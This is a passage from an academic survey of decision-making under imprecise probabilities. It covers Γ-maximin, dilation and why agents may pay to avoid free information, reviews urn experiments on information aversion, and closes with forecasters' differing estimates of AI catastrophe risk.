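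An agency using Γ-maximin would still avoid the test. With the test, it would restrict after finding the trace and proceed otherwise. Before the test, the expected payoff of that plan is as low as 1.5, compared with 2 for proceeding without the test. The problem here arises because the best act after finding the trace depends on the prior, whereas Bradley and Steele describe the problem cases as apparently all involving dilation. If the evidence showed that x was at least 0.12, restricting after finding the trace and proceeding otherwise would be best under every prior, and the test would be worth 1 to the agency. Whenever each possible result has an act that is best under every prior, Good's theorem applies to each prior and the information can't do any harm.

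Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) acknowledge in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with Good's result, but Seidenfeld later blamed Γ-maximin and recommended rejecting that decision rule and accepting dilation. Bradley and Steele agree, and regard giving up imprecise probabilities as a last resort. They cite the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein as holding the opposite view.

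Another possibility is to change how people update. The philosopher Henry Kyburg avoided dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, which conflicts with Bayes' rule. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that someone with a set of priors is sometimes better off ignoring information, even if it is relevant. A person who ignored which urn the coin had picked would keep their probability of 0.5 and take the bet. But if they knew that X was all black and Y all white, ignoring the urn would lower their average payoff by 0.5. They therefore need a way to tell when to ignore what they learn. Bradley and Steele don't think dilation is a good enough reason to abandon the usual method of updating.

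Pedersen and Wheeler question whether a rational person must always accept free information. Good's argument for accepting it assumes that people know how they will update and choose in the future. Neth shows that doubts about this can justify refusing information even with a single prior. Pedersen and Wheeler also cite probability functions that spread some of their probability evenly over infinitely many possibilities.

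Suppose E has a probability of 0.5, and someone draws a positive whole number n. If E occurs, the chance of drawing n is 1/2ⁿ. If it doesn't, every number is equally likely, so each has a probability of zero. Whatever number comes up, E becomes certain. A bet that wins $1 if E fails and loses $1 if it occurs is therefore worth $0 before the draw and −$1 after it. Someone whose only alternative is a certain loss of $0.50 would pay not to see the number, even though they have a single prior and maximize expected utility. The standard response is to ban such probabilities. Pedersen and Wheeler ask why people blame the probabilities in this case but blame the decision rule when dilation occurs. The number example needs infinitely many possible results, while dilation can occur with two, but they don't think this difference justifies treating the cases differently.

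No experiment could settle whether a rational person may ever pay to avoid free evidence. White's side would need an argument for the strong principle, that nobody may do so, which doesn't assume that a rational person can rank every pair of options. Under that assumption, the strong principle is equivalent to the weak one, that nobody ever has to pay to avoid free evidence, so the appeal of Good's principle for people with a single prior supports both equally. Defenders of permissive rules would need to explain why paying 1.4 to stay ignorant in the urn problem is acceptable, or find a rule that forbids it without requiring a single prior. Defenders of Γ-maximin can also deny that people have to choose afresh after each signal. Someone who could commit to taking the bet before learning the urn would have no reason to pay to stay ignorant.

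## Planning ahead or choosing step by step

An agency that pays to avoid a free test applies Γ-maximin twice, once before the test and again after the result. It could instead choose a complete plan beforehand, with an act for each possible result, and then follow it. Decision theorists call the step-by-step method the extensive form of a problem and planning ahead the normal form. The two methods lead to equally good choices with a single prior, but they can lead to different choices with a credal set, and free information that does harm under one method can be harmless under the other.

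### Plans that ignore the signal

Iskandar proves that under Γ-maximin, free information never has a negative value for someone who plans ahead, provided that the available plans include those that ignore the signal. Take any act a. The plan "choose a whatever the signal" has the same payoff as a in every state, so

min E_P[payoff of "always a"] = min E_P[payoff of a], with each minimum taken over the credal set.

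Every guarantee available without the signal is therefore still available with it, so the best plan is at least as good as the best constant plan, and the value of information is at least zero. The proof also requires that the signal leave the set of priors over the states unchanged, which does not hold in some of the proposals below.

In the earlier example of the disputed test for a chemical trace, the probability of a hazard is 0.08 overall, x with the trace and 0.16 − x without it. x could be anything from 0 to 0.16.

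| Plan | Expected payoff | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 2 | 2 |
| Always restrict | 0 | 0 |
| Proceed only if the trace is present | 5 − 50x | −3 |
| Proceed only if the trace is absent | 50x − 3 | −3 |

A free test is worth 0 to an agency that plans ahead, because it will always proceed, and −2 to one that chooses step by step, because it will restrict after either finding.

Iskandar also shows what can happen if constant plans are excluded. A signal z and a hidden fact s can each be 0 or 1. The choice is between a safe act that pays 0 and a bet that pays 1 if z and s match and −1 if they differ. The two values of z are equally likely, but the probability that z and s match could be anything from 0 to 1.

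| Plan | If they always match | If they always differ | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always bet | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bet only if z = 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Bet only if z = 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

Without the signal, a person can guarantee 0 by playing safe. If they see the signal and have to respond differently to its two values, they can guarantee only −1/2, so the free signal is worth −1/2. If constant plans are allowed, the signal is worth 0.

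Iskandar calls this theorem the one-decision counterpart of the problem that Bradley and Steele found, but the match isn't exact. In Iskandar's example, someone who reapplied Γ-maximin after seeing z would play safe each time and lose nothing. The harm comes from a ban on ignoring the signal. With the trace, the agency may proceed after either finding, but under its own rule it then chooses not to. Iskandar adds that people who set research priorities are always free not to act on inconclusive evidence, so the guarantee applies to them. That is true if they plan ahead, but if they choose step by step, they may no longer want to ignore a result when it arrives.

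In the agency's usual problem, with p from 0.02 to 0.30, planning ahead and choosing step by step lead to the same choices. Under a plan made in advance, the forecast becomes worthless when the top of the range reaches 1/3. An agency that chooses step by step proceeds after silence only if every prior then gives a hazard probability of at most 0.10. Silence lowers a prior of 1/3 to exactly 0.10, so the forecast becomes worthless at the same upper bound. The methods agree because the highest prior is the worst case for every plan that sometimes involves proceeding, and remains so after either result.

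### Why later choices depart from the plan

Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, uses Ellsberg's three-colour urn to explain the difficulty. Someone who uses Γ-maximin prefers a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". If each bet pays $10 and they value each dollar equally, the first has a minimum expected payoff of $6.67 and the second only $3.33.

Now suppose they learn whether the ball is yellow before they choose. If it is yellow, they win with either bet. If it isn't, they have to choose between red and black. Red now has a probability of at least 1/3, while black's could be 0, so they choose red. In effect, they end up with "red or yellow", although they would have chosen "black or yellow" in advance. Someone who foresees this would pay up to $3.33 not to learn whether the ball is yellow.

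They abandon the plan because it relied on a hedge. If the urn holds few black balls, it holds many yellow ones, so a bet on both colours has a known chance of winning. Once they learn that the ball isn't yellow, the yellow balls can no longer make up for a shortage of black ones.

According to *Blackwell's Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences* (Li and Zhou, 2015), the economist Marciano Siniscalchi showed in 2011 that people may refuse free information in order to commit to the act that looks best beforehand. They then have to weigh the benefit of a better-informed choice against the loss of commitment. Here the information has no such benefit, because someone who could keep to "black or yellow" would gain nothing from learning whether the ball is yellow.

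### Choosing beliefs that make the two methods agree

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider identified in 2003 a type of credal set for which this conflict can't arise. Suppose someone will see a result y and then choose an act whose payoff depends on a state θ. Their set of joint beliefs Q is rectangular for that result if

Q = { μ(y) q_y(θ) : μ in M, and q_y in Q_y for each y },

where M contains the possible distributions over results and Q_y contains the possible beliefs about θ after result y. In other words, any distribution over the results can go with any belief after one result and any belief after another. With such a set, the person can work backwards from the last choice, as someone with a single prior can, and reach a plan that they will still want to follow.

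The agency's beliefs about the trace aren't rectangular, because if the probability of a hazard is 0.16 with the trace, it must be 0 without it. The smallest rectangular set that contains these beliefs lets the two probabilities vary separately from 0 to 0.16, so p itself could be anywhere in that range. Proceeding could then have an expected payoff of −6 even before the test, so the agency restricts from the start. It no longer has any reason to pay to avoid the test, but it gives up an expected payoff of 2 under every one of its original priors.

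Ellsberg's urn has the same problem. For beliefs to be rectangular with respect to learning whether the ball is yellow, the probability of red would have to range from 1/9 to 1, although the person knows it is 1/3. They would then prefer "red or yellow" from the start. Widening the set this way removes the inconsistency but also the usual preference for known odds.

Hill nevertheless defends rectangular sets. The standard argument assumes that a person expects to learn either that the ball is yellow or that it isn't. Someone who thinks they might also learn nothing faces a different decision. Their initial preference between the two bets isn't a plan for any single later situation, so it can't conflict with their preference in that situation. Hill concludes that people whose beliefs aren't rectangular may be consistent, and that an economist who finds them inconsistent may have wrongly assumed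 that they expect certain information.

On this view, accepting an offer of information changes what a person expects to believe later, and should change their beliefs even before any result arrives. Hill compares this to a worker whose chance of a bonus depends on how much effort they choose to put in. Hill proves that, for someone using Γ-maximin, the offered information is harmless in every decision they might face if and only if their credal set after accepting lies inside the set they would have had after refusing.

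The enlarged set for the trace fails this test because it contains priors that the agency had ruled out. The only rectangular sets inside the agency's original set are those with a single value of x. The agency would therefore have to decide exactly what the trace means just because it had agreed to look for it. The comparison with effort doesn't support this, because working harder changes the chance of a bonus, while agreeing to a test is no evidence about what a trace means. Elga made a similar objection to people who narrow their probabilities to fit whatever they have just done.

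Hill's account is more convincing when accepting information has a hidden drawback. For example, a manager has a spy on a competitor's board and expects to learn its strategy in one market. Someone offers to reveal its strategy in another market for free, but accepting would expose the spy. The manager may reasonably refuse, because the spy's information could be worth more than the information on offer. The agency, however, would lose no other source of information by testing for the trace.

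A set can also be rectangular for one source of information and not for another. Hill notes that only a set with a single prior is rectangular for every source. An agency deciding which of two tests to buy might therefore have to value each with a different set of beliefs, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

### When updating first brings in outside beliefs

Statisticians who use credal sets often update first and then apply the worst-case rule, because this is usually easier to calculate. In *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, the economist Cheaheon Lim asks when this is legitimate. The main example is a regulator who must approve or reject a policy using a study of a different population. The policy's effect in the study population is either −2 or +2, with equal probability. The regulator thinks the expected effect in the target population is −t in the first case and +t in the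 second, with t anywhere from 1 to 3, so the overall expected effect is zero for every t. The study reports the correct sign with probability q, where q is at least one half.

Suppose the regulator will approve whatever the study reports, and measure the loss from approving as minus the effect. Before the study, the expected loss is 0 under every prior. After an unfavourable report, it is (2q − 1)t, which is highest at t = 3. After a favourable report, it is −(2q − 1)t, which is highest at t = 1. The two reports are equally likely, so the average of the two worst cases is

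½ × 3(2q − 1) − ½ × (2q − 1) = 2q − 1.

Approval therefore looks worse the more accurate the study is, even though the regulator is ignoring the study. With q = 0.75, the loss is 0.5. The calculation assumes that t is 3 after bad news and 1 after good news, but no prior in the regulator's set allows both. With a perfectly accurate study, this is equivalent to assuming that effects of −3 and +1 are equally likely, which would make the expected effect −1, a value the regulator had ruled out.

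A regulator who can respond to the report would approve only after good news, and in this example both methods recommend that. But the study becomes harmful if approval also brings a guaranteed benefit of 1, with q still 0.75. Approving without the study is then worth 1. After bad news, the expected payoff of approval could be as low as −0.5, so a regulator who chooses step by step rejects. Evaluated before the study, approving only after good news guarantees an expected payoff of just 0.75, so the free study is worth −0.25. A regulator who could commit in advance to approving whatever the report says would avoid this loss.

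Lim's theorem covers cases in which every prior gives the same probabilities for the data. Averaging the updated credal sets, weighted by the probabilities of the results, gives back the original set only if the person has definite probabilities for everything the data can help to distinguish, so that their ambiguity concerns only differences the data can't reveal. What they believe in one case must also not restrict what they may believe in another. The regulator breaks this last requirement by using the same t for both cases. If the expected effect could be anything from −3 to −1 in one case and anything from 1 to 3 in the other, with no link between them, the worst-case loss from approving would be 1 both before and after updating, however accurate the study was.

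Lim recommends applying Γ-maximin after updating only when this condition holds, and otherwise treats planning ahead as the benchmark. The condition affects how analysts should build credal sets. A set meets it if it allows limited departures from a reference distribution separately within each group of indistinguishable possibilities, but a set that allows limited departures from the prior as a whole generally doesn't. The agency's beliefs about the trace fail the condition for the same reason as the regulator's, since a value of x in one case fixes the value in the other at 0.16 − x. The theorem doesn't apply to the agency's usual forecast, because the probability of an alarm ranges from about 11% at p = 0.02 to 31% at p = 0.30.

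### Better and worse sources of information

People who plan ahead can also rank some sources of information without knowing what decision they will face. One source is more informative than another if adding random noise to it can reproduce the other. The statistician David Blackwell proved the standard result for single priors in the early 1950s. He showed that one source is more informative than another if and only if it is worth at least as much to every expected-utility maximizer in every decision.

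The agency's usual forecast is more informative in this sense than the cruder one, which raises an alarm in 60% of hazardous cases and 20% of harmless ones. Someone could produce the cruder forecast from the usual one by randomly cancelling two in seven of its alarms and adding an alarm in one in seven of the cases where it raised none. But no added noise could turn the usual forecast into a test that raises an alarm in 50% of hazardous cases and 5% of harmless ones, so Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank the forecast above that test. At p = 0.012, the test is worth about 0.05 and the forecast is worth nothing, while at p = 0.05 the forecast is worth more than the test.

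Li and Zhou extend the theorem to a broad class of ambiguity-averse rules that includes Γ-maximin and the smooth model. They assume that people can commit to a plan and know the source's error rates. One direction of the proof extends the argument about constant plans. A person with the better source can achieve anything they could with the noisier one by adding the noise themselves. Having more options can't lower the score of the best one, so this direction doesn't depend on ambiguity aversion.

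The converse does depend on the decision rule. Someone who thinks any state is possible and judges each plan by its best case would value all sources equally, so their valuations wouldn't show which source was more informative. Li and Zhou acknowledge that the theorem can fail when people can't commit to a plan. Under Γ-maximin, the theorem still holds without commitment if the credal set is rectangular for both sources being compared. Lim's version for people who choose after updating requires their beliefs to meet the condition described above.

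The error rates may be uncertain too. Suppose the agency knows only that its forecast catches between 75% and 85% of hazards. At p = 0.30 and a catch rate of 75%, following the forecast has an expected payoff of −0.45. Under Γ-maximin, an agency that plans ahead would ignore the forecast, so the forecast would have no value but would do no harm.

Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, study signals of this kind, but they value a signal by its worth after the person has updated. In their approach, probability can stay attached to a group of possibilities when the evidence doesn't divide it among them. One example has two urns of ten balls each. The first holds 6 green balls, 3 blue ones and 1 of unknown colour, and the second holds 2 green, 5 blue and 3 unknown. Each urn is equally likely to be the right one, and a person wins 1 for naming the right urn. Before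 choosing, the person may see the colour of a ball drawn from that urn.

After seeing a green ball, the person assigns probability 6/11 to the first urn and 2/9 to the second, leaving the remaining 23/99 undivided between them. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko suppose that the person dislikes ambiguity and values a prize of 1 with completely unknown odds at 1/4. Naming the more probable urn is then worth about 0.6 after either colour, compared with 0.5 without seeing a ball, so the information is worth about 0.1.

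With ten more balls about which the person knows nothing, not even which urn they are in, the undivided probability is one third before the person sees a ball and about 0.6 afterwards. If the person values completely unknown odds at less than about 0.22, and is neutral towards ambiguity about which colour they will see, they would rather not look. Someone who could commit to ignoring the colour would have no reason to refuse to look.

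Eichberger and Pasichnichenko prove a theorem like Blackwell's for these signals. It applies to people who are neutral towards ambiguity about which signal they will receive, whatever their attitude to ambiguity about the outcome. One source counts as more informative than another only if averaging its updated beliefs in suitable proportions gives the other's updated beliefs. By this definition, seeing a ball isn't more informative than seeing nothing, because the beliefs after green and after blue don't average back to the original ones. The theorem is therefore compatible with someone refusing to look at the ball.

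### Trusting or binding a later self

People can pay to avoid evidence and still regard their better-informed selves as the better judges. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, uses this to answer the charge that people with imprecise probabilities don't value evidence. For people with a single prior, deferring to an expert means that, on the supposition that the expert gives a claim a certain probability, they give it that probability too. Molinari notes that they defer to their informed selves in this sense.

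The same principle is harder to accept when applied to whole ranges. The agency knows that its probability for a hazard will range from 0 to 0.16 whatever the test finds, so it would have to adopt that range now, even though it knows that p is 0.08. Rectangular beliefs require the same widening. Molinari rejects this version of the principle and proposes two others, Strong and Weak Total Trust, under which people with imprecise probabilities do defer to their informed selves. This answers the charge that such people treat evidence as worthless, but Molinari accepts that they may still pay to avoid it. The agency could trust what it will believe after the test and still expect to make a choice then that it disapproves of now.

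In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye argues that "resolute" people, who are certain to follow the plan that was best in advance, should always prefer more evidence to less when both are free, because evidence makes more plans available. For example, a perfectly reliable weather forecast lets someone carry an umbrella exactly when it rains. No plan can achieve that with a forecast that is right 70% of the time. The argument doesn't depend on expected utility theory, and Ye also applies it to theories in which people give extra weight to bad outcomes for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

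Whether it is rational to be resolute is harder to settle. Suppose the agency plans to proceed whatever the test finds, and the test finds the trace. Γ-maximin, applied afresh, now favours restricting, so an agency with the same evidence but no earlier plan would restrict. Anyone who agrees with Elga that the same beliefs and payoffs should lead to the same choice will ask why the plan should make a difference.

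One answer is to treat the plan as a bargain between people with different priors. Someone who is sure that the trace is a sign of danger (x = 0.16) would prefer to proceed only if it is absent. Someone who is sure that it is a sign of safety (x = 0) would prefer to proceed only if it is present. Each thinks their own plan is worth 5 and the other's is worth −3. They can agree to proceed in either case, which both think is worth 2. Once the test finds the trace, the first person would like to back out, but both benefited from an agreement that neither could break. A public agency could make such an agreement harder to break by publishing its plan before it orders the test.

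## What people pay to learn unknown odds

Under Γ-maximin, someone who makes a new choice after each signal should sometimes pay to avoid information. Someone who has a single prior, or who decides in advance how to respond to each signal, should never do this. Economists have tested these predictions with real money, mostly by offering students bets on draws from urns.

### Information that destroys a hedge

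Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, ran an experiment with 115 people at Heidelberg University, using two urns with 21 balls each. Five balls were green and numbered 1, five were blue and numbered 2, and the other eleven were an unknown mix of green balls numbered 3 and blue balls numbered 4. One bet paid €10 for a 1 or 2, the other paid €10 for a 3 or 4, and both paid €4 otherwise. The mix didn't affect the chance of winning, which was 10/21 for the first bet and 11/21 for the second.

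Before anyone chose, the experimenters drew a ball from the second urn and announced its colour but not its number. If it was green, it had to be a 1 or a 3, so any blue 4s could no longer make up for a shortage of green 3s. The chance of a 3 could then be anywhere from 0 to 11/16. Bets on this urn paid €0.50 more, win or lose. Participants picked a bet on each urn and then chose between their two picks. The experimenters paid out on one randomly selected choice.

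Overall, 61.7% chose the urn whose ball they knew nothing about, giving up the €0.50 bonus. A person with a single prior that treats the two colours alike would not do this, since they would still think the second bet had an 11/21 chance of winning. Under Γ-maximin, the choice depends on how wide a range of mixes the person considers. Someone who thinks the urn holds between four and seven green 3s needs a bonus of about €0.48 to accept the bet with the known colour, so €0.50 is just enough. They need about €0.84 if they think it could hold between three and eight, and about €1.27 if they rule out no mix. A person who uses the smooth model and chooses after hearing the colour would also refuse the bet with the known colour if they were averse enough to ambiguity.

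Two further choices, similar to those with Ellsberg's three-colour urn, measured each participant's attitude to ambiguity.

| Attitude to ambiguity | People | Gave up the €0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Averse | 39 | 77% |
| Neutral | 68 | 54% |
| Seeking | 8 | 50% |

Ambiguity-averse people were clearly more likely to refuse, but ambiguity aversion explains only part of the 61.7%. More than half of those who refused were ambiguity-neutral, and the 54% refusal rate among neutral people is close to the 50% that random choice would produce.

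Kops and Pasichnichenko argue that the participants weren't confused. Those who refused the €0.50 were 1.14 points less confident, on a five-point scale, about their bet on the second urn than about their bet on the first, compared with 0.41 points for the others. They also gave similar estimates of the number of green balls in each urn, so they apparently didn't think the second urn was worse. In the 2023 published version, Kops and Pasichnichenko add that neither a dislike of complexity nor information of doubtful reliability can reproduce the results.

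A more basic limitation of the design is that everyone already knew the colour of the second ball, so nobody had to decide whether to hear it. They chose between a bet with known odds and a bet with unknown odds that paid €0.50 more. This is close to Ellsberg's original choice between two urns, so it isn't surprising that ambiguity-averse people preferred the known odds. Before the draw, a person could have planned to bet on 3 and 4 whatever the colour, for an 11/21 chance of winning and the extra €0.50. The experiment doesn't show whether people would turn down that plan.

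### Messages that may be true or false

Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, asked people to value a message before receiving it. They recruited 91 Princeton undergraduates and analysed the answers of 89. Participants could win $20 by guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. A computer then displayed a message naming the ball's colour, and a chip drawn from a bag of unknown composition determined whether the message was true.

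Suppose the chance that the message is true could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. After either message, the probability of each colour widens from exactly 50% to that same range, an effect called dilation. A person who uses Γ-maximin and is indifferent to risk would value the bet at $10 before the message and $4 after it. They would refuse to hear the message even if hearing it added $5 to the prize, the largest increase on offer.

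| | Averse (35 people) | Neutral (37) | Seeking (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valued the bet less after the message | 31% | 3% | 12% |
| Valued it the same | 57% | 68% | 29% |
| Valued it more | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| Would hear the message only for a larger prize | 37% | 43% | 18% |
| Put no value on the message | 51% | 51% | 65% |
| Would accept a smaller prize to hear it | 11% | 5% | 18% |

Most ambiguity-averse people didn't change their valuation after the message, and the more averse among them were no more likely to do so. Γ-maximin applied after the message therefore predicts their behaviour poorly. It also poorly predicts how people value the message itself, since ambiguity-neutral people were slightly more likely than averse ones to want compensation for hearing it. Ambiguity aversion can't explain that difference. A dislike of complicated or useless messages seems a more likely explanation.

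Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest two explanations for why ambiguity-averse people didn't react to the message. They may plan ahead. Someone who decides to bet on red whatever the message says has a 50% chance of winning under every prior. Or they may choose to ignore messages that would only make them worse off. Participants had to click on the announced colour, so they probably didn't overlook the message. Planning ahead also explains why ambiguity-seeking people valued the bet more highly, because betting on the announced colour exposes them to the unknown odds they like. It doesn't explain why most of them put no value on the message.

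Other evidence suggests that people choose step by step rather than keep to a plan. Shishkin and Ortoleva cite two earlier experiments that support this. In the Heidelberg experiment, 51% of ambiguity-averse participants bet on 1 and 2 in one urn and on 3 and 4 in the other, compared with 28% of the other participants. Someone who kept to the plan that was best in advance would have made the same bet in both urns.

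Shishkin and Ortoleva repeated the test with an urn of unknown composition. This time, the message raised the value of the bet for 34% of ambiguity-averse people and lowered it for 17%. The result doesn't count for or against Γ-maximin, because an unreliable message about an ambiguous urn can narrow the range of probabilities as well as widen it.

### Turning down a chance to learn

Sometimes the only way to learn about an uncertain option is to choose it. In *Shunning uncertainty*, Trautmann and Zeckhauser (2013) had Dutch students choose between a bag with five red and five black chips and a bag with ten chips in unknown proportions. The students bet twice on the colour of a chip drawn from their chosen bag, and the first chip was put back before the second draw. Each correct guess won €10.

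The first chip drawn from the unknown bag is evidence about the rest. A student who then bets on the colour just drawn has a 54.5% chance of winning the second bet, so the unknown bag is worth €10.45 on average, compared with €10 for the known bag. Only 39% of 33 students chose the unknown bag. With four chips in each bag, one draw reveals more and the unknown bag is worth €11.20, but only 29% of 35 students chose it. In a third group of 31, who could bet only once and so had nothing to gain from learning, 23% chose the unknown bag.

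Ambiguity aversion might justify these choices. If p is the share of red chips in the unknown bag, a student who first bets on red and then on whichever colour came up wins on average

p + p² + (1 − p)²

bets. If the bag could hold any mix of ten chips, this can be as low as 0.88, worth €8.80. Someone using Γ-maximin would therefore take the known bag and its €10. But if they tossed a coin to choose the first colour, they would win at least one bet on average whatever the mix, and the known bag would have no advantage. The students also filled the unknown bag themselves, blindfolded, from a box with 50 chips of each colour. They could in principle have calculated its odds, so the uncertainty wasn't ambiguity in the strict sense.

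Mistakes about chance are a simpler explanation for many of the choices. Nine of the 23 students who chose an unknown bag in the two-bet games then bet against the colour that had come up. This fits the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a colour becomes less likely because it has just appeared.

In a second experiment, 47 students had to draw a chip from the unknown bag before choosing a bag for a single bet. Only 36% then chose the unknown bag, although betting on the colour they had drawn would win 54.5% of the time. Of the 35 students who correctly said this colour was probably in the majority, 23 still chose the known bag. Some explained that drawing a red chip showed only that the unknown bag had at least one red chip, while the known bag certainly had five.

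That is Γ-maximin applied after the draw, when the guaranteed chance of red is 10% in one bag and 50% in the other. Before the draw, a student could plan to bet on whichever colour comes up. That plan wins with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least one half whatever the mix, so Γ-maximin would give the student no reason to prefer the known bag.

### The price of a sample

Trautmann and Zeckhauser also measured what 43 students would give up for a sample. The students could bet on a marble from a bag of four for a prize of €20, or see one marble first and bet for a smaller prize. They stated the smallest prize they would accept in return for seeing the marble. Seeing it raises the chance of winning from 50% to 61.7%, so a student who maximized expected payoff would accept a prize as low as €16.20.

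| Smallest acceptable prize | Students | Average |
|---|---|---|
| More than €18 | 8 | €19.38 |
| €14 to €18 | 20 | €15.73 |
| Less than €14 | 15 | €9.07 |

About half of the students were close to the right price, and about a third valued the sample far too highly. Even if the sample guaranteed a win, a prize of €9.07 would be worth less than the €10 a student could expect from betting without the sample.

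Γ-maximin could account for such a price. Someone who hasn't seen a sample has no guaranteed chance of winning, because the bag might contain no marbles of the chosen colour. Seeing a red marble guarantees at least a one-in-four chance of winning a bet on red. Someone who uses Γ-maximin and doesn't toss a coin to choose a colour would therefore accept any prize, however small, if they could see a marble first. Trautmann and Zeckhauser suggest that some students may have thought this way. But eight of the 15 eager students planned to ignore the sample or bet against it, which makes little sense if they were paying to learn from it. Trautmann and Zeckhauser add that the pricing method is hard to understand, so some of the low prices may be mistakes.

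People recognize the value of learning more readily when it removes all the uncertainty. In a fourth experiment, 32 students chose between a bag with one marble of each colour and a bag with two marbles of the same, unknown colour. They again bet twice, and one draw from the second bag revealed its colour, making the next bet a certain win. 75% chose the second bag. But when the same students then played the earlier two-bet game with four chips, only 31% chose the unknown bag.

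Bricet reports a similar finding by the economists Sandro Ambuehl and Shengwu Li (2018). Their participants strongly preferred information that settled a question completely and reacted too little to other improvements in its quality. If this is common, people will tend to undervalue sample information relative to perfect information. Recent work looks at practical decisions instead of urns. Brunette, Couture and Loisel (2025), in *Decisions under ambiguities and value of information*, study forest management under climate change, including the value of information that removes ambiguity and information that only reduces it. *The value of information under ambiguity* combines theory and an experiment on how farmers value early warnings of pests.

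Bricet also proposes an experiment that would avoid some of the problems with earlier ones. Participants would price samples of five sizes from two bags, one filled by a lottery with known odds and the other in a way that leaves the odds unknown. Before seeing a sample, they would state their bets for every possible result, so they would have to plan ahead.

### Confusion, curiosity and complexity

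People may pay a lot for information they can't use, or pay little for reasons other than disliking it. Bricet cites the economists Kfir Eliaz and Andrew Schotter (2010), who found that people pay for information that can't affect their decision. Bricet also reports that people in a study by Hoffman (2016) bought too little information because they were too confident in their own knowledge.

Curiosity is especially easy to mistake for ambiguity aversion. *The price for information about probabilities and its relation with risk* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2012) describes how to measure what people would pay to learn the odds of a bet, including one they have to take. Even when the bet is compulsory, people might pay out of curiosity instead of ambiguity aversion. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026), an experiment on school choice, measures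 curiosity separately, as what participants would pay for information when they have no chance of admission. The urn experiments could use a similar control by asking what people would pay to learn the composition of an urn they can't bet on.

Dislike of complexity has the opposite effect. It could make people refuse a message they would accept if it were easier to understand. Shishkin and Ortoleva note that this dislike also tends to accompany ambiguity aversion, so a correlation between ambiguity aversion and refusing information doesn't show which of the two causes the refusal. In their experiment, dislike of complexity would have lowered the value people put on bets after a message, which makes it more striking that most ambiguity-averse people's valuations stayed the same.

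Some people seem to avoid unknown odds for their own sake. In Jabarian's *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, 55% of a representative sample of 708 Americans preferred a bet with known odds to an ambiguous one that was always more likely to win. The ambiguous bet won if two balls drawn from an urn, with the first put back, were the same colour, which happens at least half the time whatever the mix of the two colours. A bet with known odds slightly below half is therefore worse under every prior, and someone using a single prior, Γ-maximin or the smooth model would reject it. Jabarian found that misunderstanding wasn't the main reason people chose it. Someone with this preference might turn down information that led to an ambiguous choice, even if every prior favoured having it.

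### What the choices show about rationality

No single model describes everyone. *Ever since Ellsberg* analyses how 154 people divided money among three assets. One asset paid off with a known probability of one third, and the other two with unknown probabilities. Single-prior models that gave all three assets equal odds were the better fit for 45% of the participants, and the Hurwicz rule was the better fit for 43%.

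The best-fitting weight on the worst case was only slightly above one half, which in this experiment corresponds to ordinary expected utility, so most people were mildly pessimistic. With a weight of 0.55, the doubtful message in the Princeton experiment would lower the value of the bet from $10 to $9.40, which is closer to the small reactions there than the fall to $4 under Γ-maximin. But the same weight can't explain the Heidelberg results, where most participants gave up €0.50 to avoid the bet with the known colour. For any symmetric range of mixes, a person with that weight would give up at most about €0.21.

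The smooth model is harder to test because people's weights on the priors are difficult to separate from their aversion to ambiguity. *Ever since Ellsberg* does not score the model separately, partly because the effect of ambiguity aversion is hard to distinguish from the scale on which the model measures utility.

A rule might predict every choice people make and still be a bad guide to choosing. The gambler's fallacy fits the bets of about two in five students who chose an unknown bag, and nobody defends it as rational. The choices people make after someone explains the problem are better evidence of how they should choose. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, found that people's choices partly reflected an incomplete understanding of the problem. Further explanation moved choices towards those that ambiguity-aversion models recommend, whether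 or not a single prior could also justify them. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that people find this behaviour appealing as a standard, which makes it harder to dismiss ambiguity aversion as simple confusion.

But people can find a choice appealing without endorsing everything the rule behind it implies. Someone may want to avoid unknown odds and still think it foolish to pay to stay ignorant. To test this, experimenters could repeat the Heidelberg choice before drawing the ball and explain that betting on 3 and 4 whatever the colour has the same 11/21 chance of winning and pays €0.50 more. If people still refused, they would be knowingly accepting the cost of Γ-maximin, though a defender of Good's principle could still say they were wrong.

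## What forecasts are worth when estimates of AI catastrophe disagree

The experimenters could have found the odds in those urn bets by counting the balls, but nobody has a comparable way to find the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Informed estimates run from about 0.1% to well above 20%. If the agency's technology were an advanced AI system, some experts would put p far below the cut-off of 0.10 and others far above it.

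### How far apart the estimates are

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For months, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" (generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions) tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A follow-up study in April and May 2023, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, focused on AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. They recruited the experts through the project's funder and the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in such risks. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

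In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

| Group | Year | Event before or by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | The same | 3% |
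| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | The same | 12% |
| Sceptics | 2023 | AI causes extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | 0.12% |
| Concerned experts | 2023 | The same | 20% |
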